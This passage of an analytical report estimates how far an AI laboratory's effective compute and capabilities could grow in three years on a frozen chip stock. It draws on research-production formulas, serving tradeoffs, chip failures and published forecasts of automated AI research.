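| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 31 million | 270,000 |

Long agentic tasks are closest to the last row, but 270,000 a day is probably too low because Epoch AI's calculation leaves out the reuse of an agent's cached history. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) report that over 95 per cent of the input in SemiAnalysis's agentic coding test came from the cache. If the chips never had to reprocess the history, the time they take to read the cache would limit their output. By Epoch AI's hardware figures, they could then generate about three times as many tokens, enough for roughly 800,000 tasks a day.

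Suppose now that tokens per task rise tenfold while better software triples the laboratory's throughput. The number of tasks it can serve changes by

3 ÷ 10 = 0.3

If each user still wants the same number of tasks, the laboratory loses 70 per cent of its users, and the number of tasks it serves falls from 270,000 a day to 81,000. Keeping everyone would take 1.67 million serving chips, more than its whole fleet. The 70 per cent loss assumes that better software triples serving efficiency over three years, which is the most that the laboratory could expect. At the low estimate of 1.3 times, it would lose 87 per cent of its users.

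Longer tasks usually have longer histories too, which reduces the number of tokens the chips can write. That number falls twelvefold between the second and third rows of the table, although reusing the cache would recover part of the loss.

Growing demand would have the same effect as longer tasks. Epoch AI notes that the number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold a year, and an outside estimate for all providers has grown at a similar rate. These token counts mix large and small models, so they are a poor guide to demand for any one model. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to grow only about 3.4 times a year, even with new chips. A laboratory's staff also compete with its customers for chips, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents has recently doubled about every month.

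The laboratory could avoid most of the loss by limiting which tasks get longer answers. If a share s of tasks used ten times as many tokens and the rest stayed the same, average use would rise by a factor of 1 + 9s. With three times the throughput, it could serve everyone as long as s stayed below 22 per cent. With 1.3 times, the limit would be about 3 per cent.

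## Estimating how fast research continues without more experiment compute

The estimate that the example laboratory would gain 3.4 to 27 times from better data and methods is based on the pace of discovery in years when researchers had more and more chips for experiments. After a freeze, they would have to keep finding improvements with a fixed stock of chips.

Finding better methods takes chips because theory seldom predicts whether a change to a language model will help. A researcher usually trains a small model with and without the change, repeats the comparison at larger sizes if the result looks good, and then checks that the change still helps when combined with the rest of the training recipe. Most ideas fail at one of these steps, and testing them still uses chips.

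Results from small tests can also be misleading. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, trained small GPT-style models of two sizes. Methods that they expected to help at any scale, including FlashAttention, together had the same effect as up to 3.5 times the training compute. Methods that they expected to help mainly in large runs made the smaller models worse and only matched the baseline as the models grew.

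However, the example laboratory could run only a few large tests. In 90 days at 30 per cent utilisation, its 400,000 experiment chips could complete four runs the size of its final run, or 400 runs a hundredth of that size.

### A formula for research

Economists often describe research with a formula that Charles Jones proposed in 1995. Applied to AI, it is

dA/dt = k × A^(1−b) × E^l

A is algorithmic efficiency, E is experiment compute, and k, b and l are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

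growth rate of A = k × E^l ÷ A^b

The constant b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1, the growth rate halves each time methods become twice as efficient, unless the laboratory adds experiment compute. The constant l measures how much the growth rate rises with more experiment compute. If l is 0.5, doubling the growth rate takes four times the experiment compute. The value of l is probably below 1, because experiments run at the same time partly duplicate one another.

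When E grows at a steady rate, the extra compute offsets the growing difficulty, and the growth rate of A settles at l ÷ b times the growth rate of E. When E stops growing, the growth rate of A falls towards zero, but slowly. Let g be the growth rate at the moment of the freeze, when efficiency is A₀. With E constant, k × E^l equals g × A₀^b, so

dA/dt = g × A₀^b × A^(1−b)

Multiplying both sides by b × A^(b−1) turns the left side into the rate of change of A^b and the right side into the constant b × g × A₀^b. A^b therefore rises in a straight line, and

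A(t) = A₀ × (1 + b g t)^(1/b)

After t years the growth rate is g ÷ (1 + b g t). If efficiency was tripling every year before the freeze, which is the middle of the published estimates, g is ln 3, or about 1.10. The table shows efficiency as a multiple of its starting level.

| Pace before the freeze | Years after it | b = 1 | b = 0.5 | Old pace continues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1 | 2.1 | 2.4 | 3 |
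| 3× a year | 2 | 3.2 | 4.4 | 9 |
| 3× a year | 3 | 4.3 | 7.0 | 27 |
| 1.5× a year | 3 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 3.4 |

The freeze slows progress only a little in the first year but a great deal by the third year, when efficiency rises by only a third if b is 1. The freeze matters much less if progress was already slow, because the laboratory then uses up the easy ideas more slowly.

It is hard to estimate b because past growth rates reveal only the ratio l ÷ b. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a ratio of 0.95 for OpenAI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three fields of AI research. If l is 1, these ratios put b between about 0.5 and 1. If l is only 0.5, b could be as low as 0.26, and three years of research on fixed chips would give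 a gain of about 11 times instead of 4 to 7.

Experiment compute would also not stay exactly constant on a fixed stock of chips, because software would get faster and some chips would fail. After three years, the example laboratory's total throughput would be between 1 and 2.5 times its starting level. At 2.5 times, with l equal to 1, the three-year gain would rise from 4.3 times to 6.4 times if b is 1, and from 7 times to about 14 times if b is 0.5. If throughput were at its starting level, the figures in the table would not change.

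### Slower compute growth and the time horizon

In November 2025, Whitfill and colleagues combined the research formula with METR's time horizon. They assumed that the horizon depends only on effective compute, C × A, where C is training compute. If a 1 per cent rise in effective compute lengthens the horizon by ε per cent, then

growth of horizon = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

As long as compute grows steadily, A grows at l ÷ b times the rate of E. If training and experiment compute grow at the same rate, this becomes

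growth of horizon = ε × (1 + l ÷ b) × growth of compute

METR's horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute had both grown at roughly constant rates since 2019, which implies that ε was roughly constant. Horizon growth is then proportional to compute growth, so halving compute growth halves horizon growth.

The result depends on treating experiment compute as the only input to better methods, so the main formula leaves out both human and AI researchers. Whitfill and colleagues made this assumption partly for simplicity and acknowledge that it is contestable, since it rules out in advance any acceleration driven by AI researchers.

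They used two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, to test the claim that ε is constant. The models within a family use nearly the same methods and differ mainly in size, so if ε is constant, plotting their horizons against training compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line with the same slope for each family. They estimated the Qwen models' horizons from benchmark scores and measured the Llama models' horizons directly, though less carefully than METR normally does.

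With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 90.6 per cent of the remaining variation. This rose to 94.9 per cent after a correction for the Llama models, which all trained on the same amount of text regardless of size. The estimated ε was 0.454, so ten times the effective compute would make the horizon about 2.8 times as long. However, the lines bent slightly downwards at the top, and the data covered only two model families. Whitfill and colleagues do not consider the evidence decisive.

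The forecast uses OpenAI's spending plans, under which the company's compute growth slows from about 2028. Models then reach a one-month horizon at 50 per cent reliability in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80 per cent reliability the delay is seven years, because models reach harder milestones later, after more years of slow compute growth. If the downward bend in the data is real, the delays are longer. A one-week horizon at 50 per cent reliability, for example, would be delayed by seven years instead of two.

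Time horizons have since doubled faster than every seven months, the rate used to calculate these dates, so the dates are probably too late with or without a slowdown. METR's finding about Anthropic is a more serious problem for the theory. Anthropic's scores began rising faster without faster growth in training compute, which the proportional rule can explain only if experiment compute grew faster.

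The rule is also wrong for the first years of a freeze. It gives only the long-run growth rate, so it implies that horizons stop growing as soon as compute does. Whitfill and colleagues could ignore the transition to that rate because inputs were growing so fast that it took only months, but on a fixed stock of chips it takes years. If efficiency was tripling each year before the freeze, the formula for constant E implies that better methods alone would still lengthen the example laboratory's horizon to about 1.9 to 2.4 times its initial length after three years.

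An appendix adds researchers to the formula. It gives their labour about two-thirds of the weight in research and gives experiment compute the rest. Halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 per cent instead of 50. The change is small because OpenAI's staff grew by a factor of 1.6 a year, much more slowly than its compute.

Under a complete freeze, however, staff would be the only input still growing. With the appendix's figures, algorithmic efficiency would settle at a growth rate of

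0.95 × 0.67 × ln 1.6 ≈ 0.30

or about 35 per cent a year. A laboratory that kept hiring would therefore never come to a complete stop in this version of the model. But the calculation assumes that people can partly replace experiments, which is the point in dispute.

### Losing nine-tenths of the chips

A 2026 analysis estimated the effect of cutting a company's R&D compute tenfold. It used the AI Futures Model, which simulates how AI progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In the median case, progress became about 6 times slower, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to 8.

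In this comparison, both versions of the company stop adding chips and staff at the same moment, and one of them also loses 90 per cent of its R&D compute. The factor of 6 therefore measures the extra slowdown from losing that compute, not how much a freeze slows a company that would otherwise have kept buying chips.

The analysis treats training as one continuous run, in which every new FLOP counts in proportion to the quality of the methods at the time. Right after a tenfold cut, progress is ten times slower. It then recovers somewhat, because better methods make each new FLOP count for more than the old ones did. Suppose that in the long run the smaller company progresses N times more slowly. To get to the same level of capability with a tenth of the chips, it needs methods 10 ÷ N times as good as the larger company's, and better methods are harder to improve. Together with the loss of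 experiments, this gives

N = 10^l × (10 ÷ N)^b

and therefore

N = 10^((l + b) ÷ (1 + b))

With l at 0.5 and b at 1, N is 5.6, close to the simulated median. If l is 1, the slowdown is the full tenfold whatever b is. How capable AI was at the time of the cut did not much affect the simulated result. Most of the uncertainty came from not knowing how fast methods are improving now. Another important input, the value of experiment compute, came from a poll of AI researchers.

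The real slowdown could be larger because some improvements require training a new model from scratch. A company with a tenth of its chips would find that much harder than continuing an old run.

This result would apply to the example laboratory if it lost about 900,000 of its million chips, for instance in a war or under an international agreement. Ordinary wear would slow progress far less. With l at 0.5 and b at 1, the same formula implies that losing a quarter of the chips at once would slow progress by a factor of about 1.24, and that losing 9 per cent would slow it by a factor of 1.07.

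### Whether AI researchers can replace experiments

The standard formula gives a decaying growth rate because nothing on the right-hand side grows except the difficulty of finding ideas. AI researchers could change that. Better methods let the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, so the amount of research would rise with A. If AI labour could fully replace both human labour and experiment compute, A would take the place of E, and the growth rate would be proportional to

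A^l ÷ A^b = A^(l − b)

When l is greater than b, each improvement makes the next one come faster. Many researchers call the result a software-driven intelligence explosion. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI and Anthropic staff and university researchers, argue that it is possible. They calculate that if l ÷ b stayed between 1.2 and 1.9 after AI had taken over all the research work, and nothing else slowed progress, progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

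Their estimate takes for granted that experiments don't limit progress, and they describe the evidence on this as mixed.

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3, and adds up the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. A quarter needed almost none, because they were faster ways of doing the same arithmetic. About half would have been possible with no more than eight H100s, or with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2, its 2019 model. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

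However, among innovations that needed a significant amount of compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. On that trend, the median requirement would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028. The example laboratory's experiment chips could perform that much computation in about five hours at 15 per cent utilisation, which would allow roughly 1,900 such projects a year.

Barnett counted only published experiments, so the totals make experiment compute look more plentiful than it is. They leave out failures, early exploration, much of the later testing at full scale, and the closed laboratories, which run the largest experiments. If every success took 100 projects of the same size, the example laboratory would have enough compute for about 19 successes a year. But researchers had little reason to save compute in those years, and they might stop bad experiments sooner if it were scarce.

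Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well labour can replace research compute from the spending choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. The measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is roughly the percentage by which companies raise their compute per worker when wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, companies can easily swap one for the other. If σ is zero, labour and compute work only in fixed proportions, so extra researchers without extra compute add nothing.

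Whitfill and Wu's first estimate counts research compute in FLOP and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour replaces compute easily. Their second counts how many experiments near the size of the company's largest training runs the compute could support, and gives a σ of −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An explosion is plausible under the first estimate, but under the second it could happen only if ideas became easier to find as methods improved.

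The data are too weak to settle the matter. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Epoch AI's estimate implies that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much outside final runs as on them. A wrong ratio matters only if the true ratio changed over time, which it probably did. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute in another way, the first version's estimate of σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the level at which an explosion becomes plausible.

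In the second version, each experiment stops needing more compute after a freeze, because the final run stops growing. But the number of experiments doesn't rise, since a better method improves the experiments and the final run by the same proportion. The example laboratory could still run only four full-size experiments every 90 days, however many AI researchers it had.

A lab with a fixed stock of chips could get around the limit on large experiments by learning more from smaller ones. If results at a thousandth of the size reliably predicted the final run, the lab could run 4,000 experiments in the time it takes to run four at full size. Chan and colleagues think more research could improve such predictions, and AI systems might be good at that research. Sanderson and colleagues' results suggest that these predictions would be hard to make for methods that help only at large scale.

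*The tasks that AI cannot do.* *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a limit that applies even with unlimited compute. If L is the amount of human research labour, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do and σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another, then for σ below 1

research capacity ≤ L ÷ (1 − α)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

If AI can do 90 per cent of the tasks and no task can substitute for another, research capacity can rise at most tenfold. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, the limit is a hundredfold. If some of the remaining 10 per cent is waiting for long training runs to finish, extra labour of any kind does little to shorten the wait.

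*Where the loop stands now.* *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, whose lead author is Tom Cunningham of METR, gives a condition for progress to accelerate by itself without more chips or staff. Three numbers multiplied together have to exceed 1:

- the return to research, which is l ÷ b;
- the gain in research effort from each extra unit of AI capability;
- the gain in capability from better methods.

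Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that multiplying effective compute by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. Each extra point therefore has to raise research effort by 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent, for the loop to sustain itself.

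They roughly estimate that each point actually raises engineers' productivity by 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early-2025 model whose effect on productivity was doubtful. In 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them four times as productive, which works out at 9 per cent a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true return is probably further below the threshold. They also think the return has been rising, and they don't rule out that it will pass 15 per cent soon.

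Even then, an acceleration could be short, because AI may quickly improve some parts of the system up to their limits and then be held back by the parts it has not improved. But in a METR (2026) note on the paper, two of its authors wrote that they did not find the evidence for any one bottleneck overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

METR tested six AI models on the NanoGPT speedrun, starting from a record set in March 2026. According to The Decoder, each model could spend up to $10,000. METR estimated that each 1 per cent improvement took human contributors about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars.

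*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples but takes only those within reach. On this view, a better model is a taller robot, so each new model would bring a burst of easy improvements, and running more copies of the same model would add little.

The agents started after other people had already found most of the easy ideas, so the test is only weak evidence about research where easy ideas remain. It does suggest that a laboratory can't make up for missing chips just by running more agents.

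### Chips for AI researchers

AI systems that do research also need chips, and when the stock is fixed, those chips have to come from other uses. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of the company's research compute used to run coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's spending on agents rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

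At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, $600 a day pays for 8 to 17 H100s running around the clock. If the example laboratory had 2,000 researchers who all used that much, their agents would need 17,000 to 33,000 chips, or 4 to 8 per cent of its experiment chips. The true number would be several times smaller if OpenAI calculated the spending at list prices, which include a large profit margin. But use has recently doubled about every month. After four more doublings, the agents would need 270,000 to 530,000 chips, which is most or all of the laboratory's experiment chips.

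The laboratory would have to stop well before that. If agents take a fifth of the experiment chips and l is 1, the remaining experiments produce improvements at 80 per cent of the old rate, so the agents have to make research 1.25 times as productive to restore that rate. They can do this by choosing better experiments, catching bugs before a run starts and stopping hopeless runs early. Software gains also help, because they make both the agents and the experiments run faster.

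### What the example laboratory would need from AI

The formula for constant E also gives the amount of extra research effort that would keep the old pace going. If AI multiplies research effort by an average of u over t years, the gain becomes

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + b g u t)^(1/b)

For efficiency to triple every year for three years on fixed chips, u has to be about 2.5 if b is 0.5 and about 8 if b is 1. For efficiency to keep growing by a factor of 1.5 a year, u has to be only 1.4 to 2.

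Productivity figures for individual workers overstate u, because labour is only one input to research. With the two-thirds weight that Whitfill and colleagues give to labour, doubling every researcher's productivity multiplies research effort by about 1.6, and quadrupling it multiplies effort by about 2.5. In a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite, technical workers estimated that AI had made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

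Improvements that AI had already brought before the freeze don't count towards u, because g includes them. To keep tripling efficiency every year, the laboratory's researchers would have to be at least four times as productive, on average over the three years, as they were when the chips stopped arriving. If research needs experiments and labour in fixed proportions, no increase in the researchers' productivity would be enough, and the laboratory could expect a gain of 2.2 to 7 times from better methods.

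## Adding the gains together over three years

A laboratory could combine all of these gains over three years without new chips, but some are available only once and several depend on the same chips. The table lists each step for the example laboratory. "Low" is the least favourable outcome for the whole three years and "high" is the most favourable.

| Step | Kind of gain | Low | High | What stops it | Evidence |
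|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving 100,000 chips from serving to final runs | One-off | 2× | 2× | Lost customers | Arithmetic on an assumed split |
| Faster pretraining software | Mostly early | 1.1× | 1.8× | The chips' peak arithmetic rate | Reviewed vendor benchmarks |
| Faster serving software | Mostly early | 1.3× | 3× | Memory bandwidth | Vendor benchmarks and one fairly independent one |
| Faster reinforcement learning (RL) software | Mostly early | 1.5× | 3× | Memory bandwidth, waiting | Weak, based on assumed utilisation |
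| Giving rollouts to older chips | One-off | Nothing | 90,000 chips | How many old chips the laboratory owns | Calculated limits |
| Better data and methods | Continuing but slowing | 2.2× | 7× | Harder ideas, fixed experiment compute | Many estimates that disagree |
| Distillation for serving | Mostly one-off | 78,000 chips | 140,000 chips | Requests the small model gets wrong | Good for the method, hypothetical for the saving |
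| Longer answers | One-off | 0.9× the tokens | 3× the tokens | Serving chips, growing demand | Good on a few benchmarks |
| Chip failures | Continuing loss | 25% lost | 9% lost | Spare parts only slow it | One 54-day training run |

Only better data and methods can keep producing gains year after year, and they slow down too.

### Counting each gain once

A chip-hour that the laboratory saves can train a model or lengthen answers, but not both. Distillation and serving software that runs 1.3 times as fast have overlapping savings, and together they free about 223,000 chips. If 100,000 of those chips go to the final training run, only 123,000 remain for longer answers.

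Distilling models for serving doesn't raise the frontier either. Ho and colleagues separate two measures of algorithmic progress, which are how much less compute it takes to reach an old score and how much the score rises with the same training compute. A laboratory trying to improve its best model needs the second, so distillation adds to the total only through the chips it frees.

The usual estimate that methods improve threefold a year already includes the gains from better data, because it compares real models, which were trained with better text and better recipes. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* uses the NanoGPT speedrun to estimate an improvement of about 1.6 times a year when data and model size stay fixed. It also finds that most of the time saved came from doing fewer operations, so little of this gain overlaps with the gain from faster software.

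Epoch AI's estimate of 10 times a year already includes gains from RL. So does the estimate of about 3.5 times a year (95 per cent interval 2 to 37) that Whitfill and colleagues inferred from time horizons.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates with similar halving times, six to eight months, but they do not all measure the same thing. One measures training compute. Another, from *The Price of Progress*, measures the price of running models, adjusted for falling hardware prices. That price reflects smaller models and faster serving software, which the example laboratory has already counted under serving.

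The estimates can also include the effects of growing compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* summarizes Gundlach and colleagues as finding that pretraining methods improved by a factor of about 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. A laboratory whose training runs have stopped growing should expect progress closer to the lower rate, which is the starting pace in the low case.

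### The sum for training

Moving 10 percentage points of the fleet out of serving roughly doubles the compute for the final training run. Software makes the run 1.5 to 2 times as fast, and better methods make it 4.3 to 7 times as efficient. Multiplied together, these gains give roughly 13 to 28 times the effective compute.

If compute had kept growing 5 times a year and methods 3 times, effective compute would have risen by 15³, or about 3,400 times, over three years. Because growth compounds, progress is best compared in powers of ten. The trend would have given 3.5 powers of ten, and the example laboratory gains between 1.1 and 1.4, which is 31 to 41 per cent of the usual progress. The next table replaces the round figures one at a time with the estimates for the example laboratory.

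| Inputs | Effective compute after three years | Trend | Share of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures | 13–28× | 3,400× | 31–41% |
| Pretraining software at 1.1–1.8× | 9.5–25× | 3,400× | 28–40% |
| Also a starting pace for methods of 1.5× a year in the low case | 4.8–25× | 420–3,400× | 26–40% |
| Also 9–25% of chips fail | 3.6–23× | 420–3,400× | 21–39% |

The trend changes with the pace of methods. If methods were improving by a factor of only 1.5 a year before the freeze, the laboratory has also lost less by freezing.

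With failures included, the final run would be equivalent to 8 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^27 FLOP at the starting level of efficiency. That is about as much as 8 to 14 months of the old trend would have provided.

Most of the low-case gain comes at the start. The table assumes that the laboratory moves its serving chips immediately and that most of the software gain comes in the first year.

| Time since the freeze | Low | High | Trend |
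|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2.8× | 7× | 7.5–15× |
| 2 years | 3.3× | 14× | 56–225× |
| 3 years | 3.6× | 23× | 420–3,400× |

In the first year, the laboratory would make between half and three-quarters of its usual progress, so outsiders might hardly notice the freeze. In the third year, effective compute would rise by only 9 per cent in the low case and about 63 per cent in the high case.

Based on Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of how time horizons depend on effective compute, the horizon would become roughly 1.8 to 4.1 times as long, compared with 16 to 40 times on the trend. A model that starts with a 16-hour horizon would reach 29 to 66 hours instead of 250 to 640. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the slope that Cunningham and colleagues use implies a gain of 8 to 20 points. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8 are 16 points apart. Both conversions assume that a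 gain in effective compute has the same effect whether it comes from better methods or more compute. Horizons have also recently grown faster than the older relationship between horizons and compute implies.

The high case also needs more text. If pretraining gets 65 per cent of the final-run chips, its raw compute would rise to about 4.9 × 10^26 FLOP. An ordinary model would then need about 57 trillion tokens, and a sparse mixture-of-experts model about 140 trillion. With 40 trillion good tokens available, the sparse model would have to train on each one 3.5 times, which is more than practitioners think is safe. The high figure is therefore more plausible for an ordinary model, or for a laboratory that can generate good synthetic text.

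### Reinforcement learning and longer answers

A tenfold increase in RL compute improves a model less than a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, so RL needs a separate calculation. If RL keeps 35 per cent of the final-run chips, moving chips from serving also doubles RL compute. Including the effects of faster software and failures, the laboratory could do 2.3 to 5.5 times as much RL per run as before the freeze. At the slope shown in o1's chart, this adds 6 to 12 points to a benchmark score in the middle of its range, or 12 to 24 points if better methods have doubled the slope.

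By Ord's rule, RL compute has to rise a thousandfold to match a tenfold increase in pretraining. The extra RL is then worth as much as multiplying pretraining by 1.3 to 1.8, which raises the total from 3.6–23 times to about 4.8–40 times. The trend also rises, because multiplying RL by 125 would be worth as much as multiplying pretraining by 5. The laboratory's share of the trend barely changes, at 20 to 38 per cent.

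Starting instead from Epoch AI's figure of 10 times a year for all training, and leaving out RL, gives a three-year gain of 13 to 65 times. The trend would then be 125,000 times, and the laboratory would make 22 to 36 per cent of that progress, measured in powers of ten. The two methods give different estimates of how much the models improve, but similar estimates of how much the freeze slows them.

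Longer answers have to run on the chips left for serving, which number 400,000 after the move. In the low case, a quarter of them fail, software makes the rest 1.3 times as fast, and distilling a better student model saves 78,000 of every 500,000 chips. Capacity then falls to 92 per cent of its starting level, so the laboratory would have to shorten its answers or turn away some users. In the high case, with few failures, software 3 times as fast and a larger saving from distillation, capacity triples. Using that capacity to triple the tokens per answer would add about 14 points at the rate Ord read from OpenAI's chart. If the number of requests also tripled, there would be no spare capacity for longer answers.

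### What moves the result most

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that algorithmic efficiency has grown by a factor of 2 to 6 a year and says experts disagree about how long this can last, especially beyond 2030. The table uses that range as one alternative. Each row changes one input to the sum for training with failures.

| Change | Effective compute after three years | Share of trend |
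|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6–23× | 21–39% |
| No chips taken from serving | 1.8–11× | 10–30% |
| Older chips take over rollouts | 3.6–33× | 21–43% |
| All experiment chips join the last run | 11–69× | 40–52% |
| Methods improve 10% a year before the freeze | 2.1–4.3× | 15–28% |
| Methods improve 2–6× a year before the freeze | 5–45× | 24–37% |
| Faster software also speeds up experiments | 3.6–45× | 21–47% |
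| AI multiplies research effort by 1.6–2.5 | 4.9–86× | 26–55% |

The 10 per cent row uses the pessimistic reading of Gundlach and colleagues, in which nearly all past progress depended on larger runs. In that case, the laboratory would get most of its improvement by diverting chips from serving customers.

Adding the experiment chips to the last training run is the largest step entirely under the laboratory's control. It makes sense only at the end, because research stops during the run.

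The possible gain from AI doing more of the research has the widest range. The factors of 1.6 and 2.5 correspond to researchers being on average two and four times as productive over the three years. At the top of this range, methods improve as fast as they did before the freeze. The laboratory still makes only 55 per cent of the usual progress, because the usual trend also includes 125 times more raw compute and the laboratory can find only about 3.3 times more.

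*A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), a note by METR's Thomas Kwa, suggests a smaller effect. In his model, AI automates a larger share of research tasks as effective compute rises, and people do the rest. Labour has only 12 to 35 per cent of the weight in research, and compute has the remainder. Kwa assumes that the numbers of chips and staff keep growing, and his median date for 99 per cent automation is late 2032.

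With chips and staff held constant in Kwa's equations and every parameter in the middle of its range, software efficiency starts out improving at a rate of 5-fold a year. The rate then slows, and efficiency rises 9.4-fold in three years. AI's share of research tasks grows from 37.5 to 57 per cent, which makes labour about 1.45 times as productive. This adds only about 5 per cent to the result because labour has so little weight in the equations. Without any further automation, efficiency would have risen 8.9-fold. With every parameter at its most favourable, efficiency rises about 40-fold, twice as much as it would without automation. Kwa calls his parameter values educated guesses.

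Automation could also stall if AI can improve only some of the necessary processes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of two necessary processes that each take half of the compute. If AI can improve only one, the overall gain can never exceed a factor of 2. The paper also cites a 2025 METR survey in which experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the pace of growth in effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, gave 8 per cent. Both groups were forecasting for a world in which new chips kept arriving, so the chance under a freeze is presumably lower.

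### Other forecasts of slower compute growth

Most published forecasts assume that compute growth slows rather than stops. In *Slowdown After 2028*, Vladimir Nesov calculates that the compute of the largest training systems was growing 3.55-fold a year, or about 160-fold over the four years to 2026. The cost of such a system was on course to rise from $4–5 billion in 2024 to $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He doubts that anyone would pay $770 billion unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then.

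Once spending stops rising, compute grows only as fast as chips get cheaper, about 1.4 times a year. Repeating the 2,000-fold increase of 2022 to 2028 would then take another 22 years, until 2050. Nesov accepted in replies to comments that spending might still rise slowly, in which case compute would grow about 1.55 times a year and reach the same level by about 2045. He does not particularly expect this future, which would also require RL to disappoint at scale and no other breakthrough to arrive.

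Three years at Nesov's slower pace would multiply raw compute by 2.7 to 3.7. The example laboratory gets 1.7 to 3.3 times from its existing chips, so the two are similar over that period. After that, Nesov's growth continues, while the laboratory has used up its one-off gains. His forecast also leaves out better methods, so 22 years is not an estimate of how long an equal gain in capability would take. If 3.55 times a year is the right trend for compute, the laboratory's share of normal progress rises slightly, to 26–44 per cent.

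Epoch AI expects a slowdown for a different reason. It estimates that every tenfold increase in a developer's compute adds about a year to the time needed to plan and build it, because the developer moves from renting chips to building data centres and eventually to waiting for new chip factories. On that basis, a trillion-dollar cluster would arrive around 2035 instead of 2030. Spending would then grow by a factor of about 1.5 a year, starting from the $15 billion of compute that Epoch AI attributes to OpenAI. Compute would grow faster, because each dollar buys more of it every year.

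The closest comparison is a run of the AI Futures Model in which experiment and training compute stop growing at the start of 2027. With one forecaster's settings, this delays an AI that can automate coding from 2030 to 2039, so progress is about 4 times slower. The example laboratory's 21 to 39 per cent of the trend is a slowdown of 2.6 to 4.7 times. The agreement is encouraging but partly a coincidence, because the AI Futures run assumes that staff keep growing, no chips fail and nobody moves chips out of serving. If compute stops growing in 2029 instead, the delay is only about a year, because by then AI in the model is already close to automating coding.

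One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* was more optimistic about research. He guessed, with low confidence, that if companies stopped adding compute and staff, algorithmic progress would take two or three years to slow to half its pace, partly because companies would learn to use what they had more carefully. The fixed-compute formula gives a halving time of 0.9 to 1.8 years when gains from methods start at three times a year. His guess implies a three-year gain from methods of 7.5 to 10 times instead of 4.3 to 7, which would put the example laboratory's total gain at about 12 to 32 times.
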